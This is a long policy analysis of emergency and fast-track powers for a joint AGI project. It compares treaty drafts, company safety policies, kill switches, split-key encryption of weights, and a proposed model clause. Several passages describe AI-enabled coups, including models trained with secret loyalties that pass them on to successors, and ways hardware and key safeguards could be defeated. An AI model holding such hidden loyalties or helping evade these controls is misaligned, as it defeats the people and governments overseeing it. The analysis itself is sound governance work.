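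The two kinds of power should have different safeguards because mistakes with one usually do more harm than mistakes with the other. In the earlier model of the WHO's decisions, acting is worthwhile if the chance of a real danger exceeds a/(a + b), where a is the harm from a false alarm and b is the harm from missing a real danger. Suppose missing a real danger does 98 units of harm. A needless one-week pause might do 2 units, so a danger that is more than 2% likely would justify pausing. A needless deployment of an unsafe model might do 98 units, so deployment would be justified only if the danger were more than 50% likely.

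These numbers are invented, but the difference is a reason to let one person stop work and to require many people's consent to speed it up. The difference shrinks when a rival is close behind, because even a short pause could then let the rival take the lead.

### MIRI's thirty-day clause

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would halt the race to superintelligence, so it includes no AGI project to fast-track. The US and China would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus. A technical body led by a Director-General would apply the rules. The Council would appoint the Director-General for four years and could recall them. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site.

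Under the emergency clause in Article III, the Director-General may immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, or the boundaries of restricted research if inaction poses a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Each Council member has a veto, so the change also lapses if the Council is deadlocked.

The clause lets the Director-General raise the limits as well as tighten them, although it was probably meant for tightening, since Article I forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. If an outsider were close to a dangerous breakthrough, the Director-General could argue that inaction is the greater risk and raise the limits so that members can train defensive models, which would still exist after the higher limits lapsed. In thirty days, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running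 at 40% of their rated speed could perform about 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times the normal limit. The two inspectors would normally have to approve such a run, but the Director-General may change the threshold for their approval too.

The clause also has no rule on whether the Director-General may reissue a lapsed change on day 31. If reissuing is allowed, a Council member's veto would have little effect, as the Reichstag found when Hindenburg's government reissued decrees the Reichstag had cancelled. The Council could recall the Director-General, but that would presumably take consensus, so a member who benefited from the change could block the recall.

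Even the rule for the first thirty days is unclear. The emergency clause keeps a change in effect for thirty days. But Article III also lets each Council member veto the technical body's decisions, and according to MIRI's commentary, quick decisions must survive such a veto. That suggests either country could cancel an emergency change within hours.

A drafter could fix most of this by allowing only tighter limits and forbidding reissue without the Council's approval. The approval rule would protect members against an overbearing official, but it would also let one member undo a precaution. If researchers found a way to train dangerous models with much less computing power, the Director-General could lower the limit at once, but either country could restore the old limit a month later by refusing its approval.

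MIRI's draft has other provisions for urgent or exceptional cases, with different defaults:

- The technical body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. A pause has no expiry date.
- It can exempt activities such as medical technology and safety evaluations from the training ban. An exemption continues unless a Council member vetoes it, so this ordinary power to loosen the limits has a weaker check than the emergency power.
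- A country that wants to move AI chips must normally give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. In an emergency it can move them first and report the move as soon as practicable. The country itself apparently decides what counts as an emergency.

The draft's most drastic power is also a power to stop AI development. According to MIRI's summary, Article XII lets members carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence, in an emergency or when other methods have failed. The attacker must publicly explain its reasons, and the Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. If that review follows the Council's usual consensus rule, the US or China could block a finding against itself. A missile strike cannot be undone, so it needs stronger safeguards than a pause in training.

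### Two approval rules in the IAIGO proposal

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a UN body that would ban unauthorised AGI development and coordinate an international research programme. Christoph wrote the report for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The research programme makes IAIGO closer to a joint AGI project than MIRI's treaty is.

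Section 5.7 gives IAIGO's Executive Council emergency powers if an AGI system behaves dangerously or unauthorised development threatens global safety. Most of these powers are for stopping or restricting AI activity. The Council could shut down high-risk systems, restrict access to computing power worldwide, impose emergency patches or controls, and coordinate an international response.

The section then sets out two procedures without explaining how they fit together, which leaves at least three possible readings. In the first procedure, the Council's Chair and at least two Deputy Chairs must approve an emergency action, and the full Council reviews it within 48 hours. In the second, two-thirds of the available Council members can adopt an emergency measure without the usual consensus, and the full Council reviews it within seven days.

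| Reading | Who must approve? | When is the review? | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The procedures are alternatives | The three officers, or two-thirds of available members | 48 hours or seven days, depending on the route | Leaders can choose the easier route |
| Both are necessary | The three officers and two-thirds of available members | Within 48 hours, to satisfy both deadlines | The Chair can block a measure that everyone else supports |
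| One follows the other | The officers first, then two-thirds of available members | After 48 hours, then again after seven days | The officers' action may or may not lapse if the vote fails |

In a crisis, each side would have a reason to prefer a different reading. If the Chair and two deputies ordered a shutdown that most of the Council opposed, they would treat their own approval as sufficient, while the majority would insist on a vote.

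The review has no default rule either. If the Council's usual consensus requirement applies, one member could keep a measure in force or end it, depending on whether consensus is needed to end the measure or to continue it. The word "available" causes another problem because section 5.7 sets no minimum attendance. If the Council had 15 members, a measure would need ten votes when all of them took part but only four when six were available. A faction could therefore gain from calling the vote when its opponents were unavailable.

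Christoph also provides for a tribunal and a hearing within 48 hours for disputes about immediate safety risks. But the Executive Council may impose provisional measures until a final ruling, so the body whose action is in dispute could also decide what happens in the meantime.

An emergency power to stop AI work can give its holder a lead if the holder may choose whom to stop. Restricting computing power worldwide while exempting IAIGO's own programme would increase that programme's lead, even if nobody decided to speed it up. In a joint AGI project, a member that controlled the emergency body could gain a lead in the same way by pausing work at other members' datacentres on safety grounds. The charter could prevent this by requiring any pause to apply equally to comparable work at every site, unless the evidence of danger concerned only one site.

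### Pauses and crisis plans in a single government's project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone, so there are no vetoes to suspend, but the paper's emergency procedures are more detailed than those in the treaty drafts.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. A designated officer would carry out the halt, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The procedure then works upwards:

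1. Within about an hour, the staff member justifies the pause to the teams that monitor compliance and risk.
2. If the threat seems credible, the matter goes within several more hours to the project's Board and a senior official in the executive branch.
3. The Board decides whether to extend the pause or resume training. Resuming should take a supermajority, meaning more than a simple majority.

The US president could also order a halt. The Board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts and get its legal authority from Congress. The project would also need a supermajority of the Board at planned checkpoints, such as before training a large model or using it inside the project. A simple majority would be enough for less risky, reversible decisions, such as adopting a new test.

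This design makes it easy to stop and hard to continue, as the difference in consequences suggests it should. Hastings-Woodhouse compares it to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. The main objection is that a disloyal employee could delay the project by raising false alarms. Requiring senior approval after the first hour limits the damage from each alarm. The project could instead let staff only request a pause, but that might be too slow if a model could become uncontrollable within hours.

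Member governments would make this problem bigger in a joint project. A founder falling behind might have its staff trigger pauses repeatedly. A charter could limit how many pauses each founder's staff may trigger without another founder's support, though a strict limit might discourage a genuine warning.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to prepare detailed plans for five crises: a US pause, threats of war, Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights and an internal coup. Planning ahead would leave less to improvise, which partly answers White's objection to relying on emergency powers. In the most specific outline, for a US pause, the government would tell China about the pause, provide evidence of the danger and seek a treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse does not suggest what the plan for Chinese AGI should contain, though that is the most important question for a power to accelerate.

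It suggests that an internal coup may require emergency shutdowns or military intervention. For security, the datacentre would have no outside network connection, so the president's order to halt would go through the designated officer. Plotters who controlled that officer could ignore the order. A joint AGI project could give officers from several founders the physical means to halt a run, so that no single founder could disable them all.

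### The six choices compared

The table covers only the main emergency procedure in each draft.

| Choice | MIRI's draft | Christoph | Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency? | The Director-General | Three Council officers, or two-thirds of available members | Any member of the technical staff, or the president |
| Who receives the power? | The Director-General | The Executive Council | The officer who halts the run, then the Board |
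| What does it cover? | Training limits, chip clusters and research boundaries | Shutdowns, access to computing power, patches, controls and coordination | Halting training |
| What can it never touch? | No list, though treaty amendments need the Council's consensus | No list | No list, but the power itself is narrow |
| When does it end? | After thirty days, unless the Council approves | No end date | When a supermajority of the Board votes to resume |
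| Who reviews it? | The Executive Council, with vetoes | The full Council, with no default rule | Two internal teams, then the Board |

In both treaty drafts, the body that declares the emergency also receives the emergency powers, an arrangement Rossiter warned against. This overlap is less worrying in Hastings-Woodhouse's project, because a staff member who halts a training run gains nothing else by doing so. The pause has no end date and lasts until a supermajority agrees to resume training, but this does little harm because a mistaken pause mostly causes delay. If a deployment likewise continued until a supermajority agreed to stop it, a minority of the Board could keep a dangerous model running.

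None of the three drafts deliberately creates an emergency power to deploy a model faster. The drafters may have judged such a power too dangerous, or they may have been more concerned about accidents than about rivals. Provisions that relax limits in response to rivals do exist, but they are exceptions to promises and rights to leave treaties.

### Company safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a written safety policy in force and has changed it several times. The first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of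 catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Those promises had an escape clause. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that the policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which a member of the company gives personal views, confirms that the policy had always warned of such revisions.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, made the main commitments themselves depend on rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires the company to delay development and deployment only in certain situations involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress.

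| What Anthropic knows about rivals | Does it have a duty to delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, now or soon, has strong safeguards | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
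| At least one such rival has weak safeguards | No |
| The evidence about rivals is unclear | No |

The last two rows follow from the conditions in the first two. One careless rival is enough to remove the duty, although Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations. The first duty begins only with clear evidence of a lead, but it ends as soon as the company stops believing that the lead is significant.

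Anthropic defends this approach as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument has force, but every developer can use it. If all of them adopted the same rule, one developer with weak protections could release the rest from their duties, and the developers with the weakest protections would again set the pace.

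In terms of the six choices, Anthropic decides whether it has lost its lead and gains the resulting freedom, with no set date for reconsidering. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose changes to it, which the board approves after consulting a separate trust. External reviewers comment on some of the company's risk reports but cannot veto a decision. A private company can bind itself as loosely as it likes, but in a joint AGI project a similar clause would let the member in charge of development relax safeguards that the other founders had relied on when they joined.

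A company can also be more cautious than its rules require. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices by developers and the societies that govern them, and sets out principles for legislation. Unlike a voluntary promise, legislation could also apply to a careless rival.

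### Leaving a treaty to catch up with a rival

A treaty's withdrawal clause could give states a similar exit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, designs an end phase for a treaty in which NATO members and China cap the computing power used for training. The treaty would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events, mainly the risk that a country outside the treaty was about to catch up.

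Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier datacentre so far took about that long. If a rival started building, a member would have time to leave before the rival could overtake it. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other parties may act to ensure the departing country cannot pursue superintelligence. Finke's shorter period makes it easier for nervous governments to sign, but it gives the others less time to respond. If the US gave notice, China would probably begin preparing to race at once, and the cap could fail before the four months were over.

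The withdrawal clause lets any member accelerate AI development without the others' agreement. Withdrawing frees the member from every restriction in the treaty, and nothing obliges it to return when the crisis ends. Finke rates such clauses low on accuracy, because an extraordinary event may have little to do with whether AI has become safe, and low on verifiability, because others may dispute that the event happened. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many states still do not recognise the withdrawal. Finke would leave the clause out if no country outside the treaty could realistically build frontier AI.

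Even without such a clause, a state might still be able to withdraw. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members could qualify. If the treaty provided for this, that argument would be harder to make, because the members would have foreseen the event. The treaty could also set conditions, such as a joint review of the evidence.

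A sunset clause on an emergency power restores the ordinary restraints when the power lapses, but the five-year limit also ends a restraint, the cap on training. On the most natural reading of Finke's proposal, a deadlock after five years would free everyone to accelerate. Finke warns that developers who expected the treaty to end would use its last months to prepare larger training runs. A joint AGI project should therefore choose a separate default for each kind of measure. An emergency deployment could lapse unless approved, while an existing safety limit could stay in force until the members agreed to relax it.

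### Evidence about a rival

All these exits depend on claims about a rival's progress, and the people who want to accelerate have a reason to exaggerate it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the incautious development of the atomic bomb on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek caused panic with its R1 model, although later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends.

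Hastings-Woodhouse would have a body strictly separate from the teams that build AGI track rivals. A joint AGI project could go further and require that body to confirm the threat before any vote on an emergency deployment. Its staff would need to come from several founding governments, because staff from only one might share that government's wish to move faster, even with no stake in the engineering.

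The project could also speed up its warnings without weakening anyone's veto. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a US system that, in its first year, cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster warnings would leave more time in a short crisis to check the evidence and hold an ordinary vote. But governments are often unwilling to reveal how they learned about a rival, so the founders might have to vote on a summary written by the member that wants to accelerate.

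## How far the comparison holds for an AGI project

All the evidence on emergency powers comes from institutions in which people did the work and could refuse to do it. Advanced AI could change that, and it could also shorten the time it takes for a temporary power to become permanent. But an AGI project's power would depend on chips and files that several governments could lock, which was not true of power in Rome or Weimar.

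### How much could change in thirty days

A thirty-day limit protects the founders only if they can still stop the emergency body on day thirty. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much AI might improve in that time. It tested AI models on eight research tasks. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The paper then compared the computing time a model needed to reach a given score with the time the best human expert needed on the same task. By this measure, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

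An ability that doubles every three months grows by a factor of 2^(t/3) in t months. That is a factor of 1.26 in thirty days and 4 in the six months of a Roman dictatorship. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how quickly AI is gaining the abilities that would help someone capture a project. The table also shows both ends of the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time (1.7 and 5.0 months).

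| Time that passes | Doubling every 1.7 months | Every 3 months | Every 5 months | Every 14.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Thirty days | 1.5 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Six months | 11.5 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 23 months, the wait for Canada's first court ruling | About 11,800 | About 200 | 24 | 3 |

The last column uses the same study's finding that the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Founders who care more about what an AI can achieve than how much computing it needs might prefer that column. The tasks were also easy to score, needed only one chip and did not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, so progress in real research could be slower. But the best model cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts, so a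 rich project could buy far more effort.

Rapid progress also makes delay more harmful. A rival that is three months behind and improving at the same rate has half the project's ability. If the project stood still for thirty days while its members argued, its lead would shrink from a factor of 2 to about 1.6, and after three months it would be gone. Rapid progress is therefore a reason for quick decisions as well as for short time limits. Reviewers could work faster if the charter gave them the same AI as the emergency body, although ministers would still need time to meet and think.

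### Whether review could come too late

Review after the fact would come too late if rapid AI progress turned the project into the de facto world government that Forethought describes. If an emergency body gained that much power between the invocation and the review, the founders could still vote to end the emergency, but they could not enforce the vote.

For this to happen, AI progress would have to be very fast, continue long enough to open a huge gap, and need little help from anyone outside the project. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists several ways these conditions could fail. The feedback loop of AI improving AI might never start, or it might fizzle out and let competitors catch up. Progress might also come to depend less on giant training runs and more on giving models longer to work on each problem, which more companies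 could afford.

Jaffe and Sherburn offer some evidence for a fizzle. They used an AI model to classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. A search of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs also found none. If further progress requires original ideas, it may slow. But efficiency on these tasks has accelerated without them, so their absence doesn't show that progress is about to stop.

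Other countries might also restrain the project before it got too far ahead, by threatening war or cutting off parts for making chips. Forethought thinks this is less likely to work against a joint project than against a single country, because a joint project would have more military power, could contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside. The members would then depend more on their ability to restrain one another.

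Forethought wants the project's constitution to be temporary, because people could design a better one later with AI's help. Its draft treaty therefore requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the three-month doubling trend somehow continued for five years, that would be 20 doublings, or a factor of about a million. By then, one of the founders might no longer need to negotiate. The draft also has no default rule for failed talks.

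### People who can refuse

Past usurpers needed helpers. A Roman dictator's troops nearly mutinied when he tried to execute his deputy, and some South Korean soldiers were reluctant to use force against legislators in 2024. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

- *Open loyalty.* Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey them. They might find this easiest in a crisis, when they can deploy AI quickly under emergency powers with little scrutiny.
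- *Secret loyalty.* Someone inside the project could train an AI to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. That AI could then build the same loyalty into the next generation.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people could keep the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves.

Exclusive access is the most immediate danger in an AGI project because it doesn't require a robot army. A fast-track clause would create exclusive access if it let the emergency body shut out the other founders on security grounds.

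A plot is easier to carry out when it needs fewer people. Suppose each person a usurper needs has an independent 1% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops the plot. With 1,000 helpers, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.004%. With ten helpers, it is 90%. Needing fewer people also helps in real plots, even though they can survive some refusals and people often wait to see what others do.

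The argument depends on AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and parts of it depend on governments and armies deploying that AI widely. People would still have to run power stations, repair datacentres and make chips until robots could replace them. But a usurper might not need to automate everything. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene.

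AI could be harder to corrupt than soldiers. Developers could train it to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. A charter could also write an emergency power's expiry date into the rules the AI learns, so that the AI stops taking the emergency body's orders when the power lapses. An AI could check a date and a vote count more easily than it could judge whether a measure was "necessary". But Forethought warns that nobody knows what an AI should do when two authorities disagree about the law. Copies of one model would also tend to give the same answer, so they might all refuse or all obey. Anyone able to retrain the model in secret could also delete the rule.

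Forethought proposes that a centralised project work in partnership with companies rather than nationalise them, and let several organisations sell access to its models. Legislatures, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the project, and no single official could make too many decisions alone. Written rules would forbid using the AI for personal or party advantage, and require the project to share its most advanced capabilities with several actors.

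Some of the technical measures would be particularly useful in an emergency. The project could take a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training and give every founder a copy. Any later change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so the founders could check that the model the emergency body deployed was the one they had approved. Independent auditors would first have to examine the training data and code for secret loyalties, since a fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty the model acquired during training.

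A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that removing well-justified safeguards takes effort that others can notice. It still advises against centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. If there is only one leading project, outside auditors might lack AI good enough to find a hidden loyalty. This objection applies to the joint project whatever its emergency rules are.

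### Members that can retaliate

The founders of an AGI project would have more ways to resist than most legislatures have. Each has its own armed forces, and several control companies that make chips or the machines that produce them. Forethought lists threats that other countries could use to persuade the US to join: withholding equipment, banning their citizens from working on American AI projects, closing their markets, starting a rival programme or attacking datacentres. Most of these would also work as punishments later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a set of proposals for international institutions, suggests that states that control the chip supply chain could deny advanced chips to countries that refuse regulation.

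These threats deter capture only if the founders are willing to accept the consequences of carrying them out. The founders must also notice a capture early, because a chip cutoff works slowly. Of the other eight founders, only Britain has nuclear weapons, and it would be extraordinary for any of them to bomb an American datacentre. The ability to retaliate is also dangerous, since a member that wrongly believed a capture had begun might attack while it still could. Giving all founders access to the emergency body's logs would make them less likely to notice a capture too late or to act on a false alarm.

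### Kill switches as a sunset clause

An ordinary sunset clause works only if the holder of the power obeys it. The leaders of all the founders would have access to Forethought's proposed kill switches, which are a physical limit and so might work even if the holder disobeyed.

The government hosting the datacentre could easily defeat a simple off button by cutting the cable that carries the signal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a dead man's switch, which stops the chips unless someone keeps giving permission.

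1. Each chip contains thousands of small security circuits, and each circuit controls something that the chip needs in order to calculate.
2. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to the people who authorise use.
3. They return a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The licence adds to the circuit's allowance, and every operation uses some of it up.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part and the chip no longer works properly.

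Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100 chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar licence for a set amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or slows. In an AGI project, the founders could license an emergency deployment for seven days at a time. If too few of them signed the next licence, the chips would stop even if the emergency body wanted to continue, so the hardware itself would enforce the rule that a power lapses without approval.

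The chip licensing scheme could fail in several ways. A thief who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would never work again. Petrie would reduce the first risk by requiring several independent parties to sign, and the second by storing backups in different places. A broken connection could also stop the chips. Licences that last for days would leave time for repairs, but they would let a usurper keep using the chips until the licences expired.

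Physical access is a more serious problem. Petrie mainly aims to stop a well-funded group, such as a secret billion-dollar project, from using stolen chips. Stopping a state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds is more ambitious. If the US captured the project, it would hold the half of the chips on its soil and have access to the companies that designed many of them.

The technology is not ready either. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates chips with built-in off-switches as still needing research and development. They could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. A single project could install the new chips in its own datacentres first, but perhaps not before it built AGI. A related idea is to require several governments to sign before a training run starts. Ansari rates this as speculative. It has no prototype,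 and nobody has settled what should happen when one government doesn't respond.

Kill switches could also cause the deadlock that a fast-track clause is meant to prevent. Forethought leaves open whether one founder could use them alone. If so, and if each of the nine founders had an independent 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or as a threat, the project would have a 17% chance each year of at least one needless shutdown. Requiring four founders to agree would make accidental shutdowns very unlikely, but four could still use the switches to bargain. The project could limit the damage by running each emergency deployment on separate chips, so that refusing to renew its licence would not stop the project's other work.

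Governments may not accept the switches. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a warning that even allied countries might avoid chips that someone else could turn off. The paper recommends that any shutdown require authorisation from several governments, and that the rules expire unless renewed.

### Splitting the model weights

Forethought also suggests encrypting the model weights, if technically feasible, so that two-thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can read them. The project could do this by giving each founder a share of a single secret key.

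The standard method is Shamir secret sharing. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) explains that a chosen number of shares recovers the secret, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two people should be able to recover it. The project draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each person a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Many lines pass through one point, so one person can't work out the secret, but two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Real systems use a form of arithmetic that hides the secret completely. For a threshold of six, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

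Nine founders can form 84 groups of six, 28 of which exclude the US. Six smaller founders could therefore unlock the model without the US, even though the US can block any major decision when the founders vote. The US might refuse to join on those terms. The project could instead give the US a second key that is required for every decryption, but the US could then lock everyone else out of the model.

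Using the model is harder to control than storing it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes several ways for parties to share control of a running model, but found little earlier research on some of them. One method is to compute on data that stay encrypted. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model this way needed about five minutes for each token (a word or part of a word). At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half days, and the most advanced models are probably much larger. In practice, the founders would have to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controlled the computers might then copy them.

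Another approach is to give each party a different piece of the model. Martic, Leike and colleagues tested this in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) by measuring how much training someone would need to rebuild a missing piece. The amount depended more on the type and position of the missing parameters than on their number. They thought the approach might work where training is very expensive, but a founder with half the project's computing power could probably do more retraining than anyone else.

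Requiring too many keys makes deadlock more likely. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to cancel the result of its election in November 2025. Three trustees each held part of the key, and one lost a part when all three were needed. The association required only two of the three for the new election. If each of nine founders had a 5% chance of losing its share, a rule requiring all nine would fail 37% of the time, while a rule requiring six would fail about 0.06% of the time. The lower threshold protects against lost keys, but four founders could still cause deadlock by refusing to use theirs.

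Split keys can control when an emergency deployment begins, but they cannot stop a usurper from keeping a copy of weights that the founders have already unlocked. Timed licences might end the deployment, as long as the usurper has no unrestricted chips to run that copy on. The founders would need both safeguards, and neither would be reliable against a state that had prepared in advance.

### When a clause is worth the risk

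A fast-track clause is worth having if it prevents more harm from delay than it adds in risk of capture. Let e be the yearly chance of a real emergency, L the loss from delay that the clause would avoid, c the yearly chance of capture that the clause adds, and K the cost of capture. The founders gain if

e × L > c × K.

The clause's expected benefit equals its expected harm when c = eL/K. Suppose the chance of a real emergency is 5% a year (e), the avoidable delay would do 10 units of harm (L), and capture would do 100 (K). The clause is then worthwhile if it adds less than 0.5 percentage points a year to the chance of capture (c). The last column of the table assumes it adds 0.3.

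| Assumption | e | L | K | Break-even c | Worthwhile at 0.3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 10 | 100 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Emergencies are rarer | 1% | 10 | 100 | 0.1% | No |
| Delay lets a rival take control of the world | 5% | 100 | 100 | 5% | Yes |
| Capture would be permanent and much worse | 5% | 10 | 1,000 | 0.05% | No |
| Faster ordinary votes already avoid most of the delay | 5% | 2 | 100 | 0.1% | No |
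| The US considers only its own losses from an American capture | 5% | 10 | 10 | 5% | Yes |

These numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the answer. The last row helps explain why the founders might never agree. The US could rationally support a clause that the others should reject, even if they all made the same forecast of rivals and emergencies.

False alarms matter too, because the emergency body could misuse any invocation. If the project has one real emergency and one false alarm every 20 years on average, the clause would be used 0.1 times a year. The record of the 62 Roman dictators from 363 BC onwards is consistent with a risk as high as about 4.7% per use. With that risk, c would be 0.47%, just below the break-even point in the starting case. With three false alarms for every real emergency, c would rise to 0.94% and the clause would do more harm than good. The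 risk in an AGI project could be much higher than the Roman figure.

A fast-track clause might also add less risk than it first appears to, or even reduce it. Without a clause, a frightened member might break the charter and keep whatever it seized, as Machiavelli would have expected. If a written procedure led that member to act within limits instead, the clause would make capture less likely.

### A model clause

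The following clause is for a project with Forethought's nine founders. It gives a small committee seven days to act before it needs the other founders' agreement.

1. *Stopping work.* Any founder may halt a training run or deployment for 72 hours. The halt applies to comparable work at every site. It continues if three founders support it, and no founder may repeat it alone on the same evidence.
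2. *Declaring an emergency.* A panel with staff from at least four founders must confirm in writing that a rival, a theft or an attack poses a danger that an ordinary vote could not meet in time. The panel gains no power by doing so.
3. *Deciding.* A committee of three founders may then act if all three agree. One is the US. Each of the other eight founders casts one vote every year, and the two with the most votes join the US on the committee.
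4. *Permitted measures.* The committee may deploy one named model for one named defensive purpose, or cut off a rival's access to the project's computing power.
5. *Forbidden measures.* It may not release weights, change the AI's loyalties, amend the treaty, alter votes, suspend or replace a founder, postpone a council meeting, or restrict any founder's access to logs.
6. *Ending.* Each measure lapses after seven days unless six founders approve it for up to thirty more. Every further extension needs the same approval. The committee may not reissue a lapsed measure without that approval. Where the technology allows, the chips' licences expire at the same time.
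7. *Reviewing.* Within sixty days, the founders vote separately on whether the committee acted lawfully and whether any lasting effects should remain. The committee's members may not vote on their own conduct.
8. *Renewing the clause.* The whole clause expires after two years unless six founders renew it.

Under the election rule in line 3, any three of the eight founders can win a committee seat by voting together. An extension needs six votes, so at least three founders from outside the committee must support it.

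| Line | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hastings-Woodhouse's staff pauses, and the danger in Christoph's draft that a selective shutdown gives one programme a lead |
| 2 | The euro area's emergency vote, in which the bodies that declare the emergency have no vote on the loan |
| 3 | Germany's Joint Committee, which includes members from several parties |
| 4 | The US tariff ruling, and statistical studies in which an emergency's benefits to the executive predicted outcomes better than how hard it was to declare |
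| 5 | The dissolution of the Reichstag in 1930, and the commissioners who cast Prussia's votes in 1933 |
| 6 | Canada's anti-terrorism powers, which lapsed in 2007 because the government did not control the renewal vote, and the risk in MIRI's draft that an official could reissue a lapsed change |
| 7 | The separate treatment of Lincoln's military orders and his detentions, and Canada's ruling against an emergency that had achieved its aim |
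| 8 | The American surveillance powers that lapsed in 2020 because Congress could not agree on a new law |

The evidence for these lines is uneven. Only line 4 is supported by cross-country statistics, and those cover states rather than joint projects. Line 5 responds to well-documented failures, but mostly in one country. Line 3 is largely a guess, because Germany has never used its Joint Committee in an emergency. The exact periods of 72 hours, seven days and two years are matters of judgment, because no study has compared such limits.

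A deployment can also do permanent harm within seven days. The clause cannot prevent that, but it reduces the risk by requiring three governments to agree on one model and one purpose. If the founders think the remaining risk is too high, they could delete the power to deploy and keep the power to cut off a rival.

### The case for having no clause

Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI will make emergency powers more dangerous. He is a law professor writing about American presidents, but much of his argument applies to an AGI project. He says past emergencies mostly ended, while an AI arms race could be a permanent reason for special powers. After an attack, the government might set up surveillance within hours and keep it after the danger had passed. It could act before Congress or the courts had time to respond, and its own AI systems might decide what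 counted as an emergency. His view of the past is too generous, since the US emergency over Iran has been in force since 1979, but that strengthens the worry about permanent emergencies.

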